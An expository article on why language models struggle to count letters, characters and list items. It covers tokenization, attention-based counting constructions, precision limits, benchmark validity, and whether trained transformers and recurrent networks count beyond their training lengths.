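# How language models count characters, tokens and list items

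## How language models receive text and what counting asks of them

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To write, the model picks a likely piece, appends it and predicts again. People routinely ask models to count things, such as the letters in a word or the names in a list. Models also have to count in some tasks that don't explicitly ask for it, such as continuing a text file with a fixed line width, where the model must insert each line break before the line grows too long.

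In the best-known counting failure, language models for a long time gave confident wrong answers when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, an introduction to language models for researchers in other fields, traces the failure to the form in which models receive text. Leading models now answer that question correctly. But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports trials from November 2025 in which leading models still miscounted after small changes, such as adding an r to the word or replacing it with a made-up word.

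### Tokens

Neural networks work on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each one with a whole number. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a token as "a word or word-part". In English, most common words are one token, usually with the space before them attached, while rarer words break into several. Words in other languages break into more tokens. In the textbook's German example, "Trägheit" (inertia) and "Energieinhalt" (energy content) are three tokens each.

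Most models use a subword tokenizer, which learns its tokens from data. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this many thousands of times. Barolo puts the resulting vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Because the merges are based on frequency, token boundaries may not fall where a reader would divide the text.

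The blogger legoktm showed in *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "strawberry", with no space before it, into str, aw and berry, which the model receives as the numbers 496, 675 and 15717. The split depends on the tokenizer and on spacing. *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which the word follows a space inside a sentence and GPT-4o's tokenizer turns it into the single token 101830.

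The number 15717 doesn't indicate that berry has two r's or that it has five letters. A model can have such sub-token information only if it learned it in training, for example from texts that spell words out.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that processes all the tokens of an input in parallel. The model first replaces each token number with an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. Each token position then has its own vector, which the model's layers change step by step. In the 2025 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin describe this as a residual stream, in which each component takes its input from the vector at a position and adds its output back to that vector. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers.

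Each layer has two main kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions. At position i it computes a weighted average over the positions up to and including i:

aᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

Here vⱼ is a transformed copy of the vector at position j, and the weights α are positive and sum to one. The head sets each weight by comparing a "query" computed from the vector at position i with a "key" computed from the vector at position j, so a head can give most of its weight to, say, the commas in a list. An MLP block, which the textbook calls a feedforward layer, transforms the vector at each position without input from other positions.

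A token's embedding can store a fact about that token, such as the number of r's in "berry", or an MLP block can supply it. A total that spans several tokens requires attention heads, because no other component carries information between positions. Attention heads are awkward for counting because they take averages, and the average of ten identical vectors is the same as the average of a hundred.

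After the last layer, the model multiplies the last position's vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs again. If it answers with a count immediately, it therefore has to compute that count in a fixed number of layers. Writing out its reasoning first allows more computation, because every intermediate token becomes input for the next run. It can also turn letters that were hidden inside tokens into tokens of their own, as when the model first writes out s, t, r, a, w and so on, with separators between them.

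### Five tasks that go by the name of counting

Researchers use the word "counting" for tasks that differ in what the unit is and in whether the model's input shows it.

| Task | Unit | Does the input show each unit as a separate token? |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in a word | One occurrence of a given letter | Usually not: a token often holds several letters |
| Characters in a line | Every character since the last line break, spaces included | No: each token adds its own length |
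| Repetitions of one token | One occurrence of the token | Yes |
| Items in a list | One entry | Partly: an entry may take several tokens, but commas or line breaks mark where it ends |
| Target items among distractors | One entry of the right kind | Partly, as in any list, and the model must also tell targets from the rest |

The line-length task is the one models perform unprompted. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) defines the count at a given token as the number of characters since the last line break, including the token's own characters. One of its examples is the Gettysburg Address with lines of at most 40 characters. "Four score and seven years ago our" has 34 characters. The next word, "fathers", would bring the line to 42 with its space and seven letters, so the break has to come before it. Predicting that break requires the running total, the width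 of the earlier lines and the length of a word the model has not yet written, none of which is given directly in the input.

Ten copies of a common word, separated by spaces, usually become ten tokens, but ten copies of the letter a in an unbroken row usually become fewer. This is because tokenizers often merge two to four consecutive letters into one token, as Zhang, Cao and You (2024) note in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*. Getting one letter per token requires a separator between the letters. Zhang and colleagues found that commas or spaces alone may merge with the neighbouring letter, while quotation marks together with commas keep the letters separate.

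When a list contains distractors, such as tools mixed in with the fruits to be counted, the model has to decide whether each entry belongs before it can add. A wrong total can come from a wrong decision, such as whether a tomato is a fruit, as easily as from bad addition. Counting the r's in a word is similar, with the other letters as distractors, except that tokens hide both the r's and the other letters.

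### Lookup and addition

Counting letters in a tokenized word takes two operations. The model must have the number of target letters in each token, which is a lookup, and it must add these numbers up. For GPT-4's version of "strawberry", str holds one r, aw holds none and berry holds two:

1 + 0 + 2 = 3

*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction when it lists what could make a word's letters hard to count. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into un, bel and ievable. The letter e occurs once in bel and twice in ievable, so a model has to know both counts and add them. Zhang and colleagues call knowing which letters a token contains "token awareness". They point out that a model that counts perfectly would still fail on "strawberry" at the first token if it had not learned how many r's str contains.

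Counting a letter in a word can take recall, addition or both, depending on the tokenizer, so the same question can test recall in one model and addition in another. If "strawberry" is a single token, the model has nothing to add and must recall the count. If spaces separate the letters, looking up each one is trivial, but the model has to add over ten positions.

It is seldom possible to tell from the final answer which operation went wrong. Suppose a model receives "strawberry" as str, aw and berry, and answers "two" when asked how many r's it contains. The model may have the wrong count for berry (1 + 0 + 1), or it may have the right count for each token but leave out the r in str when adding them (0 + 0 + 2).

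It is tempting to conclude that a model which never receives letters cannot count them exactly. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, shows why this does not follow. Suppose that the text is simply the strings of its tokens z₁, z₂, …, zₙ joined end to end, and write #ₐ for the number of times the character a occurs. Then for any ASCII character, a class that includes the unaccented English letters,

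#ₐ(z₁z₂…zₙ) = #ₐ(z₁) + #ₐ(z₂) + … + #ₐ(zₙ)

This holds because every occurrence of the character lies inside exactly one token, so the per-token counts sum to the count for the whole text. The restriction to ASCII matters because a byte-level tokenizer can split an accented letter, which takes up more than one byte, across two tokens. Because the vocabulary is finite, the per-token counts fit in a finite table. For 200,000 tokens and 26 letters, the table would have about five million entries, most of them zero, far fewer than the 405 billion parameters of the largest Llama 3.1 model.

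The proposition concerns what is possible in principle, not whether any trained model has learned such a table or whether a transformer can reliably carry out the sum when the text is long. Boman also notes that a model's failure on a task does not establish that its architecture makes the task impossible. He suggests two comparisons to separate the explanations. One gives the model the same string in a different but valid tokenization. The other inserts a correct spelling of the word before the answer, and then a slightly corrupted one. If the correct spelling corrects the count, the error was probably in the lookup rather than the addition.

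### Looking inside the model

Behavioural tests of this kind look only at a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to the model's internal vectors can also study where it stores a count and how it uses it. Four tools are common in this work.

A linear probe is essentially a weighted sum that researchers train to predict some quantity from the model's vectors. If a probe can use the vector at each comma to predict how many items have appeared so far, then that vector contains information about the count. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to a vector from a middle layer, which shows what answer that layer would give if it were the last. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the lens does not always work well, because training never pushed the middle layers to use the final layer's format.

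The other two tools, activation patching and ablation, interfere with the computation. *MicroLens* (2026), which presents a viewer for residual streams, describes activation patching as replacing an internal value with its value from another prompt and measuring the effect. For example, a researcher might run a model on a five-item list and an eight-item list, copy a vector from the eight-item run into the five-item run, and check whether the answer moves from five towards eight. Ablation removes a component or a set of directions in the vectors, often by setting them to zero, to find out what the model can no longer do.

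Probes and lenses show that information is present in a model, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it. This is a problem for counting research because a count tends to rise along with other quantities. In a list of one-word items, the tenth item also comes later in the text than the ninth, so a probe that appears to detect the count may be detecting the position.

In their work on line lengths, Gurnee and colleagues used a linear probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and it predicted the character count almost perfectly (an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect). They did not accept this as proof that the model held the count in the form the probe assumed. They went on to remove and to replace the directions that carried the count, and the model's predictions of line breaks changed.

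Interventions also have weaknesses. The directions that a researcher removes may serve other purposes too, in which case the damage is weak evidence about counting in particular. Boman adds that reducing errors with a change doesn't show that the change targeted their only cause, since it also affects everything downstream.

### What a counting score measures

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers had to judge tests of things like personality that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models, and found that 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity.

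The first difficulty with counting tests is choosing which ability to measure. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) treats letter counting as a test of sub-token understanding and deliberately avoids complex reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used letter counts to study counting ability, on the grounds that changing the unit from words to letters leaves the counting task the same. Both uses are defensible, but a low score points to missing knowledge about tokens in the first and to a weakness in keeping a tally in the second.

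The meaning of a score therefore depends on how the model produced its answer. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which discusses psychological tests given to language models, uses the term "mechanistic substitution" for cases where a model reaches an answer by a different process from the one assumed in interpreting the score. This can make a model look better than it is. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* presents evidence that developers have trained recent models on the strawberry question itself, and a model that has memorised "three" gets the same score as one that looked up three tokens and added. Substitution can also make a model look worse than it is, when a gap in its knowledge of spelling is mistaken for an inability to count.

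Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a composite ability separately, and testing directly for any knowledge that a task requires but is not meant to measure. For letter counting, that would mean asking a model how many r's are in each of "str", "aw" and "berry" before asking about "strawberry", and giving it an addition task of similar length in which every unit is already a separate token.

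## What theory says a transformer can count

Even if a model represents how many r's each token contains, it still has to add these numbers up, and attention heads output averages, which reflect proportions rather than totals. Suppose a head gives equal weight to every token in a sequence of zeros and ones. Half of the weight falls on ones in both "10" and "1100", so the head outputs the same vector for both. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair to prove that a transformer cannot count if it has no information about positions and every token attends to the whole sequence. Adding layers does not help, because at every layer the zeros in both sequences have the same vector, and so do the ones.

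Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* by writing an input out twice, which doubles every count but leaves every average unchanged. They note that questions about proportions don't have this problem. A model can tell that most of the tokens are 1s without knowing how many 1s there are.

### Using a token that occurs exactly once

To turn an average into a total, the model needs something in the input that occurs a known number of times. Many language models receive a special token at the start of every input. Because this token occurs exactly once, the fraction of a head's attention it receives can indicate how many other tokens share that attention.

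Suppose a head gives the same score s to the start token and to each of k matching tokens, and a much lower score to everything else. The softmax function turns these scores into weights, and the weight on the start token is

eˢ / (eˢ + k·eˢ + remainder) ≈ 1/(k + 1)

The remainder comes from the tokens that do not match and is negligible when their scores are low enough. If the start token's value vector also has a 1 in some coordinate where the matching tokens have a 0, the head's output in that coordinate is w = 1/(k + 1), and a later layer can recover the count as k = 1/w − 1.

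The same method can count letters. If "strawberry" is split into the tokens str, aw and berry, a head that attends equally to the start token and these three tokens averages their r counts of 0, 1, 0 and 2 to get 3/4. Dividing by the start token's weight of 1/4 gives 3.

Yehudai and colleagues prove that an MLP block of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, needs a width proportional to n to turn 1/k into k for every count k up to n. Their construction uses four units for each possible count.

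Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, show that a model can avoid computing k as a quantity if its output has a separate score for each possible answer. A language model has such scores wherever a number is a single token. The right answer only needs the highest score, which it gets as long as the weights for different counts stay in order. The model's parameters then don't have to grow with the count, but the margin between the right answer and its neighbours shrinks. In the models Shaffy and colleagues trained, the smallest margin fell from about 10⁻³ for inputs of up to 100 tokens to about 10⁻⁶ for inputs of up to 1,000.

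### Where neighbouring counts merge

The start token's weights for counts of k and k + 1 differ by 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), so the gap shrinks roughly as 1/k². Language models often store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. The last column of the table shows how many bfloat16 steps separate the two weights after rounding.

| Counts | Weights on the start token | Difference | Steps apart in bfloat16 |
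|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.25 and 0.2 | 0.05 | 51 |
| 50 and 51 | 0.01961 and 0.01923 | 0.00038 | 3 |
| 189 and 190 | 0.005263 and 0.005236 | 0.000028 | 0 |

The counts 189 and 190, represented as 1/190 and 1/191, are the first pair that bfloat16 rounds to the same value. Between 1/256 and 1/128, bfloat16 numbers are 1/32,768 apart. In units of that spacing, 1/190 is 172.46 and 1/191 is 171.56, so both round to 172. By the high 400s, three or four neighbouring counts share each value.

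Counts can become indistinguishable at much smaller values than the table suggests, because a head adds its output to the residual stream and bfloat16 numbers are spaced further apart as they get larger. If the coordinate already holds a 1, the sums for counts of 13 and 14 round to the same number. A model can also distinguish larger counts than the table suggests, for example by spreading a count over several coordinates.

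Another remedy is to give the start token more weight than a matching token. If it has γ times the weight, k matching tokens together receive k/(k + γ) of the attention. With γ = 100, the gap between 50 and 51 grows from 0.0004 to 0.0044, but the gap between 3 and 4 shrinks. Shaffy and colleagues analyze a model with one attention head that outputs its count as a single number, rounded to the nearest integer. For this model to count correctly up to L, γ has to grow with L² and the longest parameter vectors have to grow in proportion to L.

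Layer normalization, which rescales vectors to a standard length, changes these rates. If it comes after attention and has a learned scale, the parameter vectors only have to grow with L to the power 3/4. If it comes before attention and has no learned scale, it limits γ, and the model cannot count correctly for inputs beyond a certain length unless it also learns its query and key projections, which determine how it compares tokens.

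### Counting heads in trained models

Small trained models learn something like the start-token construction. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers to report, for every token in a sequence, how often that token occurs. The sequences had 10 tokens drawn from 32 types. One model with a start token and only two hidden units in its MLP block was 99.9% accurate, and its attention weight on the start token tracked the count. Models with softmax attention but no start token came close to full accuracy only when they had about one hidden unit per token type or more.

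In *Contextual Counting*, Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) trained models to count the 1s inside bracketed regions of a 512-token sequence. In the best model, the head that produced the count attended only to the 1s in the relevant region and to the start token. The model's probabilities spread over more candidate answers as the true count rose, as expected if neighbouring counts move closer together.

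Evidence from real language models is more limited. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a vector down into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a feature in head 10 of the first layer that tended to be more active when the word "games" occurred several times. They present this as a case of counting and cite the start-token construction, which they credit to work from 2021 and 2023, as a way for a head to count.

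The evidence is a handful of texts marked with the feature's activity, which tends to rise with repetition. This does not establish that the head distinguishes four occurrences from five, that the start token's weight encodes the count, or that GPT-2 uses the feature in its predictions.

### Vocabularies larger than the token vectors

Yehudai and colleagues study how counting gets harder as the number of different tokens grows. In their main task, Query Count, the model must report how many times the last token of a sequence appears in that sequence. For "a a b b a c c d a" the answer is 4. In their notation, n is the length of the input, m is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and d is the embedding dimension, the number of entries in each token's vector.

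If d is at least m, every token can have its own coordinate, with a 1 there and a 0 everywhere else. A head that attends equally to all positions then outputs the histogram, which is (4, 2, 2, 1) in the example, divided by the input length n. An MLP block reads off the entry for the last token. To turn that entry into a count, the model also needs n, which position information or a start token can supply.

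If m is larger than d, there are too few coordinates and some token vectors must overlap. Take two token vectors v₁ and v₂ of length one, and an input with c copies of token 2 and n − c copies of token 1. Reading the histogram in the direction of v₂ gives

c + (n − c)(v₁·v₂)

The second term is interference from the wrong token. When m is at least 2d, the Welch bound guarantees that some pair of tokens has an overlap v₁·v₂ of at least 1/√(2d − 1) in size. For 100 tokens and 50 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.1, so 10 copies of one token among 90 copies of another can be counted as 19.

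A model can avoid this interference if the last token attends only to copies of itself, a construction that Yehudai and colleagues call CountAttend. Each of the c copies then receives a weight of 1/c. A position marker on the last token lets the model read that token's weight, just as the start token's weight gave 1/(k + 1). This works even when d is only slightly larger than the logarithm of m, but it requires the wide MLP block that inverts 1/c and attention scores that grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The threshold at d = m is therefore a limit on the histogram method rather than on counting in general.

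Yehudai and colleagues also prove a bound for transformers of any depth. Consider N copies of one token followed by a query token. The answer is N + 1 if the query is the same token and 1 if it is different. When there are many token vectors in few dimensions, at least two of them lie close together. For m vectors in d dimensions, none longer than R, the closest pair is at most 2R/(m^(1/d) − 1) apart. If the query is one of these two tokens, swapping one for the other in the N repeated positions barely changes the input but changes the answer by N. The network needs large weights to turn such a small difference in input into such a large difference in output.

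This formula gives no useful bound at the size of real models. With 200,000 tokens and the 16,384 dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.00075, so the formula places the closest pair within about 2,700R of each other, but two vectors of length R can never be more than 2R apart. The formula only improves on that limit when m exceeds 2ᵈ, so it doesn't support the paper's broader statement that exact counting needs weights that grow with the vocabulary whenever m exceeds d. The dependence on N does hold at any size, but only for a network that outputs its count as a single number. Shaffy and colleagues' result shows how a model can avoid that dependence by outputting one score per answer.

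Reporting how often the most frequent token occurs is harder. For a single layer, Yehudai and colleagues prove that the product of the dimension, the number of heads and the bits of precision must grow in proportion to the smaller of n and m. In their proof, each half of the input lists the members of a set, so a token occurs twice only if the two sets share a member. The attention heads must pass on enough information about the first half to check it against the second. The argument does not extend to deeper models, which can spread the information over many positions.

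To test the theory, Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions, on inputs of 50 to 200 tokens and vocabularies of 16 to 512. Errors grew with the vocabulary until the models did no better than guessing the average count. More dimensions delayed this, as did more layers and heads. The paper's abstract reports a strict drop in performance at d = m, but its results section describes a steady decline. A steady decline fits the idea that overlap builds up gradually and gives little support to a sharp threshold.

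### Long runs of the same token

Barbero and colleagues extend the problem of shrinking gaps from a single head to the whole network. They compare an input with the same input plus one more copy of its last token, such as a row of 50 ones and a row of 51. They assume that the influence of position information fades to nothing with distance. As the input gets longer, one extra copy changes the attention weights less and less, so the two inputs' vectors at the last position become nearly identical after the first layer and, by the same reasoning, after every later layer. Once the difference is smaller than the rounding error, the model has to give both inputs the same answer, and at least one answer is wrong. They call this representational collapse.

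They measured it in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, asking the model to count the ones in a row of ones. At about 50 digits, adding another digit changed the last layer's vectors by little more than the rounding error. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits varied. When the task was instead to copy a long row of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

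The theorem does not give the length at which collapse sets in, and its assumption about positions may not hold. Many models use rotary position encoding, which makes the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that the influence of this encoding may not always fade with distance. In response, they simulated a single untrained layer, and the vectors converged under all four treatments of position they tried. For Gemma, the direct measurement is therefore better evidence than the theorem.

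### Comparing counts without totals

Many questions about counts have a yes-or-no answer, and a model can settle a surprising number of them using proportions. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, add an end marker that occurs exactly once and let every head attend equally to all positions. Suppose the question is whether the square of the number of a's exceeds the number of b's. Write A and B for the two counts and n + 1 for the length of the input with its marker. Averaging gives the proportions A/(n + 1) and B/(n + 1), and the marker's own proportion is 1/(n + 1). The model can then compare

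A/(n + 1) × A/(n + 1) with B/(n + 1) × 1/(n + 1)

Both sides have the same denominator, so the left side is larger exactly when A² is larger than B.

A transformer can do the multiplication in two steps. An MLP block keeps a stored proportion at the positions that hold an a and sets it to zero elsewhere. The next attention layer averages the result, which multiplies the proportion by A/(n + 1). By repeating these steps in more layers, a transformer without position information can test any polynomial inequality in the counts, and any combination of such tests. Sälzer and colleagues argue that earlier results covered only linear comparisons, such as whether there are more a's than b's. They also trained small transformers to test whether B is at most A, A² and so on up to A⁵, and accuracy was at least 99% on inputs of up to 500 tokens.

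Sälzer and colleagues prove that transformers without position information cannot determine whether a count is even or odd if each head averages over the tokens with the highest score, though other researchers have built transformers with position information that can. The constructions also need precision that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, whereas bfloat16 has a fixed precision. To report a count using yes-or-no tests, a model would need a separate test for every possible answer.

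### What written reasoning changes

People usually count by keeping a running total and adding one for each item. A transformer that did this in a single run would use up its layers, as Shaffy and colleagues point out. Each step takes another layer because a position cannot read the total that the previous position is still computing in the same layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so it could not count 200 items one at a time, although it might still count them in parallel with the start-token method.

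Written reasoning removes this limit, because each run only has to find the last total the model wrote, look at the next item and add one. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as using more computation to gain expressive power, which means the model can compute a larger range of functions.

Barbero and colleagues argue that written reasoning does not fix the failures they describe, because the model still chooses each written token using a single vector of limited precision. However, their collapse theorem concerns inputs that end in a repeated token, so it does not apply to a tally written as 1, 2, 3. Keeping its place in the list is harder for the model, since in a row of 200 identical tokens, nothing in the tokens themselves distinguishes the 57th from the 58th. Yehudai and colleagues report a failure of this kind in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model,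 on a list of 20 numbers, even though the numbers were not all the same. Counting the 2s step by step, the model wrote down a 2 that was not in the list and got seven instead of six.

### What exists and what training finds

An impossibility proof applies to every setting of the weights, but only under its assumptions, such as fixed precision or position information that fades with distance. A construction proves that some setting of the weights does the task, but not that training would produce it or that a particular model uses it.

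Even very small models can fail to learn counting methods that are possible in theory. Behrens and colleagues worked out by hand how a model with vectors of only four entries could count 32 types of token in sequences of 10, but none of their trained models learned to do it. They suspect the solution requires too much numerical precision for training to find it. Shaffy and colleagues capped the length of every parameter vector at 3,000 in a model for which they could guarantee correct counts up to 86,535. The best trained version counted correctly only up to 10,000.

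## Whether models trained from scratch learn to count past their training lengths

Researchers need to know exactly which counts a model saw in training to test whether it learned a general counting rule, so they usually train small models themselves. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained such models to test inductive counting, which means counting by a rule that still works for totals larger than any seen in training. The rule, which comes from research on children, is that if a number word refers to sets of n things, the next word in the list refers to sets of n + 1.

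According to that research, children learn one at a time what the numbers up to about five mean, then quickly generalise to all the others. They need to be able to recite the number words first, but reciting is a separate skill. The equivalent test for a model is to teach it that 51 comes after 50, show it only rows of up to 50 symbols, and then check whether it answers "51" for a row of 51.

### Counting to 100 after training on 50

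In the basic task, the input is a row of a's and the model gives the running count at every position. Chang and Bisk trained models on rows of 50 a's and tested them on rows of 100, scoring only the positions past 50. Every number was a single token, so the task did not depend on the letters inside tokens.

A model that was never trained to output "73" may fail to count that far simply because the word is new to it. Chang and Bisk therefore added the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, 100 to the training data. Their transformers learned to reproduce it perfectly, but still scored 0% on counts above 50.

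They then tried several variants of the task:

- **Helper token:** the model sees up to 100 b's in training but only 50 a's. This tests whether counting transfers from one symbol to another.
- **Shifted start:** the row begins with a number, and the model counts up from there. After "45" come 46, 47 and so on. The model sees every number up to 100 as an answer, but never more than 50 a's.
- **Modulo 10:** the model gives only the remainder after division by ten.
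- **Selective:** ten symbols are mixed together and the model keeps a separate count for each. No count exceeds ten, but the test rows are longer than the training rows.
- **Selective, modulo 4:** this combines the last two, with training rows of 64 and test rows of 128.

Only the shifted start strictly tests inductive counting, because it alone requires the model to count a larger set than any it has seen, without help from another symbol or a repeating cycle of answers.

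The transformers followed the design of GPT-2 and had one, two or four layers. They differed in their position encoding, the way a model receives each token's position. Sinusoidal and learned encodings add a different vector to the token at each position. A scalar encoding uses only one entry of the vector. Rotary encoding changes only the attention scores. Chang and Bisk started the position numbers at a random point in each training row so that training would include positions past 50.

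They also trained five recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update an internal state. The Elman network and the LSTM date from the 1990s. S4, Mamba and RWKV are newer and can train in parallel, as transformers do. The table gives each four-layer model's accuracy past the training length, taken from the best of five runs.

| Model | Helper token | Shifted start | Modulo 10 | Selective | Selective, modulo 4 |
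|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position encoding | 100% | 46% | 12% | 100% | 92% |
| Transformer, sinusoidal | 72% | 49% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Transformer, learned | 69% | 52% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Transformer, rotary | 100% | 99% | 12% | 53% | 40% |
| Transformer, scalar | 100% | 84% | 12% | 98% | 55% |
| Elman network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
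| S4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 38% |
| Mamba | 77% | 98% | 17% | 97% | 60% |
| RWKV | 100% | 94% | 13% | 100% | 57% |

The LSTM was perfect on every variant, even with a single layer. Some of the other scores varied widely by chance from run to run. On the shifted start, the scalar transformer's median run scored 31% rather than 84%, and Mamba's scored 52% rather than 98%.

### Why classic recurrent networks succeed

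An Elman network computes its state after token t from its previous state and the new token:

hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

Here σ is a nonlinear function, and the matrices W and U are the same at every step, so the network uses the same weights to go from 50 items to 51 as from 5 to 6. It cannot look back at earlier tokens, so it has to add each item to its state as it arrives. A transformer can compute each answer from the whole row without keeping a running count, and a method that works for rows of up to 50 items may not work for longer ones.

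Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much models reuse what they learn at one length. Their main task was to add numbers modulo m, which for m = 2 amounts to reporting whether the number of 1s is odd or even. They searched for the smallest training set with which a model could learn each length separately, and for the smallest with which one model could learn all the lengths together. Their sharing factor is

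κ = (sum of the separate training sets) / (joint training set)

A κ above 1 means that examples of one length help with the others. For transformers, κ was close to 1 or lower. It fell to 0.28 when the model wrote out its partial sums after the input, so one model for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as a separate model for each length. LSTMs had a κ well above 1 when they gave either the final answer alone or a partial sum at each token.

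Even on the odd-or-even task, when the models received only final answers for sequences of up to 10 numbers, a six-layer transformer needed 549 examples, while a one-layer LSTM needed 21. For sequences of up to 20, the LSTM needed 64 and the transformer never learned the task. The models with a high κ were also the ones that worked on longer sequences than they had trained on.

Recurrent networks lost this advantage when they had to write out the partial sums after reading the whole input, which requires recalling every number from a state of limited size. They are good at updating a total as they read.

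### Why no position encoding suits every variant

The modulo 10 task gives the model a row of identical tokens. Without a position encoding, every head averages identical vectors and gets the same result at every position. Rotary encoding changes the weights in that average but not the vectors, so the result is still the same at every position. Both kinds of transformer scored about 12% even at the training length. With a start token, both reached 100% at that length, but on longer sequences the four-layer models scored 9% without a position encoding and 42% with rotary encoding.

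Chang and Bisk propose that the transformers with learned and sinusoidal encodings find the first token of the row, then subtract its position from the current one, modulo 10. If the row starts at position 37, the eighth token is at position 44, and 44 − 37 + 1 = 8. The internal vectors of these models support this explanation because they formed ten clusters, one for each last digit of the position, while those of the scalar model did not. The clusters do not prove that the models use them, however. If the explanation is right, the models calculate the count from the positions the researchers supplied, without tallying tokens, which is possible because the tokens in the row are identical.

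Selective counting, by contrast, requires the model to ignore position, because a head counting the earlier copies of a token should attend to them equally wherever they are. A transformer without a position encoding has no encoded positions to ignore, and it needed only two layers to score 94%. Rotary encoding makes every comparison between tokens depend on the distance between them, and Chang and Bisk found that the attention scores of their rotary model varied most with position.

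The rotary model was the only transformer that did well on the shifted start, but it did poorly far past its training length. Tested on 200, it scored 22% after training on 50 and 11% after training on 25. Chang and Bisk know of no general method it could have learned for this task, and they regard inductive counting in transformers as unsolved.

### Why newer recurrent networks lose the advantage

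S4 and Mamba are state-space models, a family of recurrent networks that leave out the nonlinear function σ when they update the state. This lets them combine many updates into one calculation and train on a whole sequence in parallel. RWKV instead keeps a weighted average of past tokens, with less weight on older ones. Chang and Bisk suspect that the newer networks lose the ability to count because of these simpler updates.

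S4 also lacks the nonlinearity but scored 100% on both the shifted start and modulo 10, so the missing nonlinearity cannot be the whole explanation. A linear update can count modulo 10 by rotating a vector 36 degrees for each item, which returns it to its starting position after ten items. Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained a state-space model with the linear update hₜ = A(xₜ)hₜ₋₁, in which the current token determines every entry of the matrix A. This model shared what it learned across lengths much as the LSTM did, while Mamba, whose updates are more restricted, shared little more than the transformer. This suggests that the restrictions on the matrix matter more than the missing nonlinearity.

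Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, argue that recurrent models fail on long inputs because they end up in internal states they never reached in training. For some training sequences, the researchers set the model's starting state to random noise or to the final state from another sequence. After 500 steps of this training, about 0.1% of the original amount, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens could handle 128,000. Handling long text is less demanding than keeping an exact count, so the result does not show that the same training would fix counting.

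Other researchers have added recurrence to transformers. In *Rational Transductors* (2026), a transformer with an extra recurrent state learned to count modulo 5 on sequences of length 40 and generalised to lengths of up to 1,000. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that recurrence helped models track a changing state over longer sequences much more than enlarging an ordinary transformer did. The gain depended on how the input represented each operation and its position, and accuracy still fell almost to chance on much longer sequences.

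### Writing out numbers in order

An earlier result seems to contradict Chang and Bisk. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on a task they call counting. Models whose maximum training length was at least 60 were almost perfect at lengths up to 150.

In their task, the model receives two numbers and writes out every integer from the first to the second. Given 2 and 5, it writes 2, 3, 4, 5 and stops. "Length" means how many numbers it has to write. At each step, the model can

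1. look up the two numbers in the prompt,
2. stop if the last number it wrote equals the second one, and
3. otherwise write the next integer.

The model never has to compute a total. It can continue from the last number it wrote, so the hundredth step is no harder than the tenth. Because the two endpoints could be anywhere from 0 to 154, even short training sequences together covered every step from one number to the next.

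Zhou and colleagues checked that their models had learned this procedure by giving them random numbers in place of the correct sequence. The models almost always added one to the last number, whatever came before it. Their failures on long sequences usually came from stopping too early. Models trained on a single length, rather than a mixture of lengths, did not generalise at all.

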